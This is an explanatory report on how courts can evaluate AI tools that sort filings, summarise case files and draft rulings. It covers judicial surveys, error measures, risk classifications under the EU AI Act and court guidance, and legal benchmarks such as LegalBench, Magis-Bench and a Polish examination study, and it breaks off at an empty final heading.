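# Evaluating AI Tools That Courts Use to Sort Cases and Draft Rulings

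## What courts use AI for and what an evaluation has to find out

Courts in several countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) software for work that judges, clerks and registry staff have long done by hand. The software checks whether a filing is complete, builds a chronology from a long case file, looks up case law or drafts an order. An evaluation has to find out how well a tool does one of these jobs on the documents the court actually receives, and whether its users notice when it fails.

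Little evidence of that kind exists. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reviewed the rules, ethics opinions and hearing testimony on AI in the New York courts and found repeated calls for error rates and independent tests that nobody has produced. The documents instead prescribe training, checklists and careful human review. Williams thinks trial judges and legal aid offices are the wrong people to measure software and wants computer scientists to supply shared tests. Until they do, a court that wants to know whether its tool works must do much of the measuring itself.

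### Three kinds of use

A triage tool is software that sorts, ranks, routes or flags cases for court staff. The registry of India's Supreme Court built one with the technical university IIT Madras. PIB, the Indian government's press bureau, says the tool checks petitions and their annexures against the filing rules and flags possible defects, so that registry officials can spend their time on matters of substance. According to a government answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, 200 of the lawyers entitled to file in that court had received access to the prototype. Triage tools can also help with scheduling. The UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* mentions a planned tool that would help judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crime in England and Wales, find cases that are ready for trial and group similar hearings.

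For file work, courts give the tool a case file or a legal question and get back a summary, a timeline or a research answer that cites authorities. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, says in Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that he feeds the parties' filings into a tool and gets back a chronology that would take a law clerk 30 minutes to an hour. In India, the Madras High Court approved a controlled trial of an AI record assistant in a batch of arbitration matters in January 2026. Moneylife's *In a First, Madras High Court Green Lights AI-assisted Record Analysis* (2026) reports that the judge limited the tool's role so that it would not intrude on the decision.

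A drafting tool writes a first version of an order, ruling or research memo for a judge. It takes the case file, usually with an instruction about the outcome, and produces prose that looks finished. Rodriguez and two state judges told Wu that they decide first and then have the tool write a draft for them to edit. An evaluator should check whether judges do this in practice, because a draft they see before deciding can influence the decision. If the judge has already decided, the draft is less likely to change who wins, though it can still give bad reasons for a sound result.

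A single product will often do all of these tasks. An AI research assistant will write an order if asked, and a summary can turn into triage once staff use it to decide which files to open first. An evaluation therefore needs to focus on the task more than the product.

### How many courts use it

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a short questionnaire to 502 US federal judges in December 2025. They drew the sample at random from a list of 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, taking about 29% of each group. Of the 112 judges who answered, more than 60% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, 22.4% did so daily or weekly, and 38.4% never had. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Only two judges (1.8%) said they used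 AI to draft documents for filing in a case.

Jaitley and colleagues chose the judges at random, which kept them from picking judges who suited them, but they could not control who replied. Their margin of error of about nine percentage points covers only chance variation from random sampling. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had ever used an AI tool, the share of users among the 502 sampled would be about 14%; if all of them had, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the wide range is a reason to treat the survey's figures with caution. Only six appeals judges answered, too few to support conclusions about appeals courts.

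About half the judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of those had just reported using one of the listed tools. Some judges did not know whether their clerks used AI. A court that plans an evaluation by asking its judges what they use will probably get an incomplete list of tools.

A newer survey, from Brazil, found much higher use. Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, reports on a survey of 1,041 judges by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the Brazilian courts. Of these judges, 84% said they use AI at work, up from 13.3% in 2024, and about two thirds of the users draft with it. Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use. The Brazilian and American questionnaires differ, so the 84% and 60% figures are not directly comparable, but wording alone is unlikely to explain the contrast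 on drafting.

Brazil also stands out because its courts build so much of their own software. CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) counts 157 projects in 43 courts. At a committee meeting in December 2025, the CNJ (2025) noted that courts mostly keep their systems to themselves and share little through Sinapses, the national platform. This makes evaluation expensive, because a good result in one court is weak evidence about a different tool in another, and each tool has to be tested separately.

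India and England are at an earlier stage. *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (IANS, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a minister told the Indian parliament that two tools were in pilot testing. One is a research tool for judges, the Legal Research Analysis Assistant, and the other is a case management platform that transcribes and translates dictated orders. The motive is clearly the backlog in Indian courts, which the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford puts at over 50 million cases. In England, the government announced AI assistants for the Crown Court in June 2026, to help with research and case analysis after a first trial in "highly controlled environments". *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (New Law Journal, 2026) reports that the technology did not yet exist when the government made the announcement. In October 2026 the Courts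 and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* committed the senior judges to "strict safeguards and robust testing". American state courts are also running pilots, including a year-long one in Los Angeles with a tool from the start-up Learned Hand.

### How a draft comes about and where it goes wrong

Most drafting and research tools are built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces an answer word by word from the input it receives. Without any other source, an LLM relies only on patterns from its training, and an invented case name can fit those patterns as well as a real one. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, put the same question to an AI platform, whose version cited eleven cases, ten of them fake.

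Makers of legal software try to prevent this with retrieval, which means fetching documents from a database and giving them to the model so it can base its answer on them. Suppose a judge wants a draft order on whether a claim was filed too late. The software goes through roughly four steps, and each can fail differently.

If the file is on paper, it is first scanned, and optical character recognition software then turns the page images into text. The software may read a smudged "3 March" as "8 March" or miss a handwritten note in the margin, and either mistake can decide a dispute about deadlines. Williams warns that test results on clean text do not carry over to a 500-page scanned record.

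Next, the software searches the file and the legal database for passages that resemble the request in wording or meaning, and passes a limited number of them to the model. The search can miss the controlling precedent because it uses different words, or return an overruled case. A New York judge whom Williams cites complains of "jurisdictional slippage" in AI-generated filings, which ignore the appellate rulings that bind the court. The error may come from the search or from the writing, and a reader can't tell which from the finished text alone.

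In the third step, generation, the LLM writes the order from the instruction and the passages. It can overstate a holding, confuse two parties or add a fact that is in none of the papers. A judge in the federal survey had heard from a colleague about a transcript summary that included a witness who had never testified. A database of case law would not prevent an error like this, because the mistake concerns the facts.

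Citations are the last thing an evaluation has to check. A fabricated citation refers to a case or other authority that does not exist, or pairs a name with a reference that does not match it. A distorted citation refers to a real authority but misquotes it, gives the wrong page or misstates what it held. Many legal tools link each citation to its source. A working link shows that the case exists, but somebody still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

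Small failure rates add up along this chain. If each step handled 95% of the points in a file correctly, and mistakes at each step were independent, only about 81% of the points would be handled correctly at all four. Retrieval seems to help. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford study in which research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries, while Williams cites separate research in which general-purpose models made mistakes on 58% to 82% of questions about case law. These were different tests of old software, and both companies say their tools have improved significantly since. The results are reason enough to test a retrieval tool before trusting it, but they don't establish the error rate of any product on sale today.

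An evaluator who sees only the finished draft can count its mistakes but will struggle to explain them, so it helps to ask the vendor for the text that scanning produced and the passages that the search returned.

### The basic measures

Any score depends on reference labels, the answers that the evaluator treats as correct. For a defect-flagging tool, two experienced registry clerks might label 1,000 old filings as sound or as lacking a signature. If they label filings incorrectly, the score will be wrong too. Missing signatures are easy to identify, but on questions of law, as Williams points out, people often dispute what counts as correct, and the answer changes with the jurisdiction.

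The base rate is the share of all examined items that have the defect. If 100 of the 1,000 filings lack a signature, the base rate is 10%. Recall is the share of defective items that the tool flags. If it flags 80 of those 100, recall is 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are defective. If the tool also flags 40 sound filings, 80 of its 120 flags are correct, and precision is 67%.

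Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so a vendor's figure from one court can mislead another. The table shows the same tool in two imaginary registries. It catches the same share of defects in both, and wrongly flags the same share of sound filings.

| | Registry A | Registry B |
|---|---|---|
| Filings examined | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly defective (base rate) | 100 (10%) | 10 (1%) |
| Defective filings flagged (recall) | 80 (80%) | 8 (80%) |
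| Sound filings flagged by mistake | 40 | 44 |
| Correct flags among all flags (precision) | 80 of 120 (67%) | 8 of 52 (15%) |
| All filings classified correctly (accuracy) | 94% | 95% |

In Registry B, about six flags in seven are false alarms, so staff may well stop looking at them, even though accuracy has gone up slightly. A tool that never flagged anything would have even higher accuracy there, at 99%, but its recall would be zero.

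Written output can have errors of commission or errors of omission. An error of commission is a mistake in the output that a reader can check, such as a draft order that puts the hearing on 4 May when the record has it on 14 May. An error of omission is the absence of something the output should contain, such as a tenant's counterclaim. A reader can find the omission only by redoing the work, because nothing on the page points to it. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot catch such errors even in principle, which is a serious problem for every policy that relies on a judge reading the draft carefully.

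Williams argues that recall and precision belong to searches through a closed set of documents, and that statistical methods do not apply to generated text. This is fair for a single draft, since nobody knows how many things it should have contained, but it seems too strong for a batch. A court can take 200 closed cases and, before anyone sees the tool's drafts, have lawyers list the issues each order had to address. It can then count how many drafts miss at least one, because the lists provide the total against which omissions can be measured. Williams's own requirements for an evaluation system begin with failure rates for each task, and measuring those requires a procedure like this.

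### What an evaluation has to answer

Williams borrows from risk analysis to distinguish how often a failure happens, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. Williams reads the existing studies of legal AI as covering only how often particular tools failed at a single moment.

An evaluation has to measure how often a tool makes errors on each task separately, because a tool that summarises short letters well may fail on a long trial record, and an overall error rate would hide the difference. Severity needs a scale that the court fixes in advance, because a simple tally counts a misspelled name and a missed limitation defence as one error each. In triage, missing a defect is often more serious than raising a false flag. A clerk can clear a false flag in a few minutes, while a missed defect can surface months later, when the party can no longer repair it.

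The chance of catching an error depends on the reviewers as much as on the software, so a tool that makes fewer serious errors can still do more damage. For example, if one tool makes ten serious errors in every 100 drafts, nearly all of them wrong citations, and reviewers catch nine, one gets through. If a second tool makes only four, but they are omissions and reviewers catch half, two get through. Evaluators also cannot assume that review will work. In 2025, two federal judges had to correct orders with AI-generated errors after the lawyers in the cases had spotted them. The aim is what Williams, borrowing a term from research on automation, calls appropriate reliance, which means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An evaluation can measure both, and it should count rejecting everything as a failure, just like approving everything.

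An evaluation also has to compare the tool with present practice. Clerks miss defects too, and tired judges overlook counterclaims, but few courts have counted how often. The cleanest approach is to give the same files to the tool and to staff working in the usual way, score both against the same labels, and time them, including time spent checking the tool's output. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, ministers believe that the Crown Court assistants could save thousands of hours of preparation. Williams cites an argument, the "verification-value paradox", that the effort of verifying AI output often cancels most of what the tool saves. A court can measure which view is right for a given task if it records how long the work takes before introducing the tool.

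## Deciding what the tool may do and how much proof it needs

A court first has to decide which job it is testing the tool for. It can do this in a statement of use, a document of a page or two that sets out what the tool may do, what it may not do and how well it must perform. The court should write this statement before the first test. Otherwise it will be tempted to set the pass mark just below the tool's score.

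### Writing the statement of use

The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts' *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025) lists nine questions a court can start with when considering any proposed use, including what problem the court wants to solve, who would be harmed if things went wrong, and what evidence shows that the tool works. The Consortium is a partnership between the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which supports American state courts, and the Thomson Reuters Institute, part of a company that sells legal research software. If a court answers the questions only in general terms, an evaluator may have nothing to test. The statement of what the tool may do needs enough detail for two people to agree on whether it covers a given file.

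Suppose a housing court receives 6,000 applications a year from tenants who want a judge to stop their eviction. The court wants software to sort them so that clerks open the most urgent first. In its statement of the tool's task, the court specifies that the software will read the eviction date on each application and list the earliest dates first. A statement such as "Help the registry prioritise" would be too vague, because it would also allow ranking by how strong each tenant's case looks.

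The case types are typed applications on the official form, including scanned copies. Handwritten letters are excluded until the court has tested the tool on them separately, because scanning software makes different mistakes on handwriting. The users are the registry clerks. If judges will also see the list, the statement has to include them, because a judge might take a low position on it as a sign of a weak case.

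The statement then describes what happens to the output. In this court, clerks open the files in the listed order, but someone opens every file within two working days whatever its position, which limits the harm a wrong position can do. Next, the statement lists the excluded uses, which are assessing the merits, recommending an outcome and sending anything to a tenant.

Some limits depend more on what the user knows than on the task. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that several judges interviewed by the Consortium treat generative AI like a judicial intern and give it only questions whose general answer they already know. A court could require this of judges who use a research tool, but an evaluator would then have to check whether they comply.

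The last part of the statement lists the possible failures, and the clerks who do the work now are the best people to identify them. The court grades each failure. In this example, a failure is minor if a clerk can fix it in minutes, serious if it costs a party time or money, and grave if a party loses something the court can't give back. The pass marks below are invented.

| Possible failure | Severity | Pass mark |
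|---|---|---|
| Wrong order for two evictions in the same week | Minor | At most 5% of files |
| Wrong tenant's name beside a file | Serious | At most 1% of files |
| Eviction due within two working days, but file too low on the list for a clerk to open in time | Grave | Below 1% of such files, and no more often than clerks make the same mistake today |
| Application missing from the list | Grave | None, with a daily count of applications against the list |

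The last row needs a safeguard more than a test, because a simple daily count will reveal a missing file. For the other rows, the court has to set its own thresholds, since published guidance doesn't provide them. In its later guide, *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025), the AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts asks for "specific thresholds" for hallucinations, meaning invented content, but doesn't propose any. The current staff's error rate is a reasonable starting point.

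### How many files a pass mark requires

The lower the failure rate a court will accept, the more files it needs to test to show that a tool meets that limit. If a tool fails on a share *p* of files, its chance of handling *n* randomly chosen files without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The court can choose *n* so that a tool that fails at the highest acceptable rate would have only a 5% chance of passing.

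| Failure rate the court wants to rule out | Files needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

If the court wants to allow one failure in the 1% test, it needs 473 files. For the urgent evictions in the example, all 299 files must be urgent, because the others can't fail in this way. If one application in twenty is that urgent, the court receives 300 urgent ones a year, and the test would need almost all of them. A smaller court may never collect enough. It can accept weaker proof, or change the use so that the failure does less harm, for instance by having a clerk check every eviction date on the day the application arrives.

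Someone also has to approve the statement. The National Center for State Courts' *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025) recommends a governance committee that authorises AI projects and includes administrators, judges, technical staff, clerks and outsiders. That committee could also approve the statement, and any new use of the same software should go back to the committee for approval.

### The four risk levels

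The amount of proof needed depends on what is at stake. The Consortium sorts uses into four levels and assigns each a form of human review. At the lowest level, a "human-on-the-loop" supervises the output in a general way. At the next two, a "human-in-the-loop" checks and corrects the output before anyone uses it.

| Level | What it covers | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Uses with very little potential for legal harm, such as summarising meetings or retrieving data from routine filings for internal use | General supervision |
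| Moderate | Work that needs factual accuracy, where a careful person can usually find and fix errors, such as research on a reliable platform or transcription | A person verifies the content, including citations and how the text characterises them |
| High | Legal analysis that could directly affect rights or the outcome, such as drafting a substantive opinion or predicting reoffending | A person actively reviews and revises the output and makes the final decision |
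| Unacceptable | Automated decisions on matters such as incarceration, family relations or housing, and assessing whether a witness is credible | No amount of review makes the use acceptable |

The Consortium wants more rigorous testing at higher risk levels. For moderate and high-risk tools, it asks for test questions and answer keys vetted by several lawyers who know the subject and the jurisdiction. For high-risk tools, it also wants training on local statutes, procedural rules and court practice. A court can organise the answer keys itself, but it will probably have to rely on the vendor's account of much of the training.

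### Whether drafting an opinion is moderate or high risk

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation of AI, later published a table of the same four levels that rates drafting opinions as moderate. That rating comes from an earlier version of the Consortium's advice, the February 2025 text of the NCSC's principles and practices, which R Street cites. By August the Consortium had raised substantive opinions to high. The National Center for State Courts' web page *Principles & practices for AI use in courts* still gives the older rating, so a court that adopts "the NCSC levels" should write down which version it means.

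The choice of risk level affects what the reviewer has to do. Under the February guide, a person should verify citations and ensure that the output is accurate and of good quality at the moderate level. The high level requires meaningful review, revision and a human decision. A clerk can check a dozen citations without opening the case file, but has to read the file to find out whether the draft ignores a defence. The guide also calls for openness with the public about high-risk tools and community input before a court adopts them. A court that rates drafting as moderate could skip both. The rating matters less for testing, because the August guide calls for vetted answer keys at either level.

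A high rating seems better for tools that draft substantive opinions. The moderate level assumes that a diligent reviewer can usually find the errors, which isn't true of errors of omission. A two-line order that moves a hearing is different, so the Consortium rates drafting tools from moderate to high, depending on the document.

The August guide's definition of unacceptable risk includes cases where even a first draft could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously". A strict reading could rule out any draft judgment that a judge sees before deciding. The Consortium doesn't explain how to separate these cases from the high-risk drafting it allows. A statement of use can make the distinction easier to check by requiring the judge to record the outcome and brief reasons before opening the draft.

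### What the official rules require

Unlike the Consortium's advice, the European Union's AI Act is binding law. It classifies a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), helping with either activity is enough. The guidelines exclude a search engine that finds judgments by keyword but include software that picks precedents by analysing the facts of a case. High-risk systems remain legal, but they must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

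Purely ancillary administrative work is outside the category. The European Commission gives examples such as anonymising judgments, checking whether a party has paid the court fee, and assigning cases to judges by workload. The Act also has a filter for systems that would otherwise count as high-risk. A provider can claim an exemption if the system

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed,
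- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The provider makes this judgment itself, but a system that profiles people can't be exempted. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category either, because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. Courts, by contrast, often accept the promise that "a judge will check it" as enough.

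These readings could change. The European Commission's companion text, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that this date covers the administration of justice, and attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. A European court that wants to test a tool now will therefore have to set most of its own pass marks.

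Brazil's CNJ set up a similar scheme in Resolution 615/2025. According to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), it bans some uses outright, including predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend, and requires safeguards for others that it classes as high-risk. The Consortium, by contrast, classes predictions of reoffending as high-risk, so a court may use them if a person reviews the result and decides. Ferrari, a federal judge, belonged to the CNJ's working group on generative AI, so she knows the rules well but is not an outside assessor of them.

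New York's interim policy, which covers judges and court employees, starts with the type of tool. Williams quotes it as finding general-purpose AI, whether public or private, unsuitable "for legal writing and legal research" because it may produce incorrect or fabricated citations and analysis. The policy treats translation and transcription as less sensitive. The court system's technology division approves products, but only as technologically safe to use. Its approval does not cover how often a product gets the law wrong. Arizona's rules for court staff leave a similar gap. The categories described by the National Center for State Courts, such as tools approved for all purposes and tools approved for public content only, deal mainly with confidentiality.

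California leaves more to each court. Its Rule 10.430 requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy on its use, including reasonable steps to verify the output. UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals offer nonbinding principles. Neither sets an acceptable error rate. All these rules concern the courts' own use of AI, while lawyers and parties who file documents have separate duties.

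### One program at three levels

Adding one feature to the housing court's software could change its risk level. At first, the software only lists applications by eviction date. The Consortium gives retrieving data from routine filings as an example of minimal risk. The European Commission would probably exempt the list because it treats sorting by fixed categories as a narrow procedural task. If the vendor added a score for the strength of each case, the software would probably lose the exemption, because the Commission doesn't regard value judgments and rankings of that kind as narrow procedural tasks.

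A few months later, the court switches on a feature that recommends rejecting late applications. The software reads the same form as before, but the clerk now sees a proposed result. The Consortium classes this as decision support, which is high risk. The European Commission says that a system that recommends whether a case is admissible loses its exemption, even if court staff review the recommendation, unless the system makes only technical checks. Technical checks include spotting a missing signature, but not deciding whether a tenant in hospital had a good reason to miss the deadline. The court now needs to add a grave failure to the statement of use, namely a recommendation to reject an application that a judge should hear. It also needs lawyers to label the test files.

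Suppose the court then lets the software draft the rejection order. The European Commission lists software that drafts small-claims decisions or payment orders as high-risk, with no exemption, and drafting a reasoned order that ends a tenant's case is at least as close to deciding the case. This use is also high risk on the Consortium's scale. Drafting adds more possible failures, because a draft can misstate the law on deadlines or leave out the tenant's explanation. If the court let the software issue the order by itself, the use would be unacceptable on the Consortium's scale, since it would automate a decision about housing.

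The court can't treat the three functions as separate systems if they work together in practice. The European Commission assesses linked modules as a single system when their joint output materially influences a decision, so the date-reading module would lose its exemption too. This makes practical sense because an error can do far more harm once the modules are linked. Suppose the module also reads the date of the original eviction order, and mistakes 18 May for 13 May. That might do no harm in the queue. But if the software uses the date to calculate a deadline, it can treat a timely application as late, and the tenant then receives a fluent order rejecting it. Even though the module makes mistakes no more often than before, the court's old test of the queue provides little evidence about the new use.

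### Whether the levels measure risk

None of these schemes measures how often a tool fails. Risk levels can take the place of evidence, as Williams found that training and checklists do in New York. A court can label a tool "moderate", assign a reviewer and believe it has dealt with the risk without learning the tool's error rate. The European Commission explicitly reads the filter to mean that a provider that meets one of the four conditions doesn't have to assess separately whether its system poses any risk.

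This produces some odd results. The European Commission places both the transcription of hearings and software that builds a chronology from the evidence outside the high-risk category, though it acknowledges that inaccurate transcripts may affect fundamental rights. A transcript that turns "I didn't sign it" into "I did sign it" could decide a case, and a judge who has only the transcript may not notice. The Consortium more cautiously rates transcription as moderate, but it doesn't base that rating on a measured error rate either.

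Suppose a court finds serious errors in 4% of its transcripts and 5% of its draft orders. Few reviewers listen to the recordings, so they catch only a quarter of the transcript errors, but they catch four fifths of the errors in the drafts. Serious errors then remain in 3% of the transcripts and 1% of the drafts. If the court had relied on the labels alone, it would have spent most of its effort on the drafts.

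Before it has any results, a court still needs some way to decide how much to test. It can usually judge how bad a failure would be, since everyone in the housing court knows what a wrongful eviction does to a tenant, but it can't know in advance how often the tool will fail or how often clerks will notice the failures. The risk levels are useful as a rough estimate of severity, but they mislead a court that also uses them to judge how often failures will happen or be noticed. They estimate severity better when the court applies the definitions instead of matching its tool to the examples. The housing court's queue resembles the minimal-risk example of retrieving data from filings, but it doesn't meet the definition because a tenant whose file sits too low on the list could lose their home.

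The Consortium says that lawyers who assess risk must either understand how a tool works or rely on an empirical evaluation by an independent, trusted source. A court can follow that advice by using the risk level to set the minimum amount of testing, then adjusting that amount based on the results. If the queue misses urgent evictions, the court should treat it as high risk whatever its label. Good results can justify lighter checks, but only for the version and task the court tested. In the EU, good results wouldn't change the legal category, which depends on the system's intended purpose.

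## What benchmark scores show about legal reasoning and what they leave out

Vendors often quote benchmark scores before the court has run its own tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A high score shows that a model can do certain legal exercises, but not how often a product built on that model will fail on the court's own files, which the court needs to know to apply its pass marks.

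### How a legal benchmark works

To build a benchmark, researchers collect questions and decide on the reference answers. They then give every model the same questions and instructions. If the answers are yes or no, a program can count how many match the reference answers. Free text takes more work, because a person or another model has to read and mark it.

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks from 36 sources, and lawyers designed many of the tasks. They cover six types of legal reasoning: spotting an issue, recalling a rule, applying it to facts, reaching a conclusion, interpreting a text and understanding how a legal argument works. One task is to decide whether a post from a legal advice forum concerns public benefits. Of the 162 tasks, 112 have a yes/no answer and only seven require free text. Guessing gets about 50% on a yes/no task with equal numbers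 of each answer, so a score of 70% is only about 20 points better than guessing.

A model can get different scores on the same question depending on what the researchers count. In one LegalBench example, Alice sells her bike to Bob, and the model has to decide whether the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods in the United States, governs the contract. Guha and colleagues score the conclusion only on whether it is right, but they score the application of the rule on whether the explanation avoids errors and contains analysis. An answer that repeats the rule and names the Code contains no error, but it gets no credit for analysis unless it explains that a bike is a good. A vendor who quotes "LegalBench accuracy" may be reporting only the scores for conclusions.

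### A Brazilian examination for judges

Brazil selects its judges through competitive examinations, and the examiners publish rubrics listing the points an answer should contain and what each is worth. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) turns eight of these examinations from 2023 to 2025 into a benchmark of 74 questions. Fifty-eight are essay questions, many with several parts. The other 16 require the candidate to write a judgment, half of them in civil cases and half in criminal ones.

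The researchers gave the questions to 23 models and had four LLMs mark every answer from 0 to 10. Each grader saw the question, the rubric and the answer, but not the name of the model that wrote it. Computer scientists call this method "LLM-as-a-judge", where "judge" means the LLM that grades the answers. The table gives the average marks for seven of the models.

| Model | GPT-5.1 as grader | Gemini-2.5-Pro as grader | Gemini-3-Pro as grader | Claude-4.5-Opus as grader | Average |
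|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 6.45 | 7.29 | 7.43 | 6.69 | 6.97 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 6.08 | 6.86 | 7.29 | 6.46 | 6.67 |
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 5.89 | 6.74 | 6.97 | 6.24 | 6.46 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.06 | 6.60 | 6.49 | 5.75 | 6.23 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 5.77 | 6.37 | 6.67 | 5.91 | 6.18 |
| Sabiá-4 | 4.46 | 5.26 | 5.60 | 4.79 | 5.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 1.81 | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.82 |

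The best model averaged 6.97, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.34 to 7.56. The sixth-placed model's interval is 4.89 to 6.16, so the gap between the two is probably real. The intervals of the top five overlap, so a court shouldn't choose among them on this evidence. Seven of the nine researchers work for Maritaca AI, which makes the Sabiá models, but the company's best entry came eighth, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

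The overall average is the wrong figure for a court that wants a drafting tool, because essay questions make up 78% of it. Across all models, the average was 4.68 on essay questions, 4.39 on criminal judgments and 3.89 on civil judgments. Pires and colleagues also don't report how human candidates scored, so it's unclear whether a score of 6.97 would have won the model a post. The ranking covers models available around the end of 2025. Newer models may well do better, but there don't seem to be any published Magis-Bench scores for them.

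### What agreement among graders proves

Pires and colleagues checked their graders against one another with Kendall's W, a measure of how closely several rankings agree. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if they show no overall agreement. To calculate it, add up the ranks that each model received from all graders. Then take each total's distance from the average total, square it, and add the squares to get *S*. With *m* graders and *n* models, and no ties,

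W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

Suppose four graders rank three models. If they all agree, the rank totals are 4, 8 and 12, *S* (the sum of the totals' squared differences from their mean) is 32, and *W* (Kendall's measure of agreement) is 1. If one grader swaps the top two models, the totals become 5, 7 and 12, *S* falls to 26 and *W* is about 0.81. On Magis-Bench, *W* was 0.984, and removing any one grader moved no model by more than two places.

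Part of this agreement comes from how widely the models vary in quality. It is easy to agree that a model averaging 6.97 writes better answers than one averaging 1.82. Among the top five alone, the scores in the table give a W of about 0.89, which is still high but reflects more disagreement.

W also doesn't measure how generous the graders are, so it would stay the same if every grader added two points to every answer. All four graders ranked Gemini-3-Pro-Preview first, but a court with a pass mark of 7 would have accepted it based on two graders' marks and rejected it based on the marks of the other two.

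Graders can agree because they share a weakness. If all four gave higher scores to long, formal answers, their rankings would be similar even when the longest answers were legally wrong. Pires and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend that human examiners mark a sample. As a check, they gave GPT-5.2 the rubric and had it write answers, which the graders scored 9.957 on average. This shows that the graders give high scores to answers that follow the rubric, but not that they would mark down a polished answer that misapplies the law, which is the harder and more relevant test.

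### The Polish examination

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compares an LLM grader with human examiners. The study tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the small Polish model Bielik on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models took the 50-question knowledge test and the written paper, in which candidates have two hours to decide a case and write the judgment, but not the interview.

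The team ran its software once on the examination after the human candidates had finished, under the same time limits and without seeing the questions in advance. It submitted the output without corrections, and the official jury marked it by its usual standards.

On the knowledge test, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude hit its provider's limit on requests per minute, so it answered only 30 questions within the hour and got 20 right. The paper's results table counts this as 40% of the full test, while its conclusions put all three models between 70 and 74 points. The models did better on formal matters. In a separate test on 101 earlier cases, GPT-4.1 was right about 98% of the time on points such as the filing date and the fee.

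All three models failed the written paper, which required 50 of 100 points and no fundamental errors to pass. Karp and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the judgments, the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Jury, total of 100 | GPT-4o, total of 100 | Jury, legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
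| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o would have passed all three models' drafts, and its marks for the best and worst differed by only five points. Its marks for language were fairly close to the jury's. The largest difference was in the use of legal provisions, where the jury gave every draft zero. Kendall's W for the two sets of rankings is 0.75, even though the jury failed every draft and GPT-4o would have passed them all. That figure means little with only three models, but it shows that rankings can agree fairly well while the marks are far apart.

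The case concerned a bidder whose offer the public buyer had rejected over an incomplete document. According to the answer key, the bidder should win because the buyer had to ask for the missing material before rejecting the offer. Claude got the result largely right but cited provisions that don't exist and contradicted itself in its reasons. GPT-4.1 wrote the most convincing draft, which impressed the jury at first because it looked so much like a professional judgment. On closer reading, the jurors found that it had invented a problem and supported it with unrelated rulings. Bielik gave its judgment a date earlier than that of the appeal.

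This is a small study, with one written case and one LLM grader that is now old. Exam secrecy rules prevented a blind test, so the jury knew that software had written the drafts and may have judged them more strictly. But bias can't explain a citation to a provision that doesn't exist, and GPT-4o missed serious errors even when it was given the correct analysis.

However, Pires and colleagues report that LLM grades correlated strongly with human experts' scores on an earlier benchmark based on the Brazilian bar examination. Their four newer graders may also be more reliable than GPT-4o. LLM grading still needs its own test before anyone relies on it. Lawyers could mark perhaps 30 answers without knowing who wrote them, then compare their marks with the grader's for each criterion, since comparing only the totals could hide a zero for legal provisions.

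### What a score leaves out

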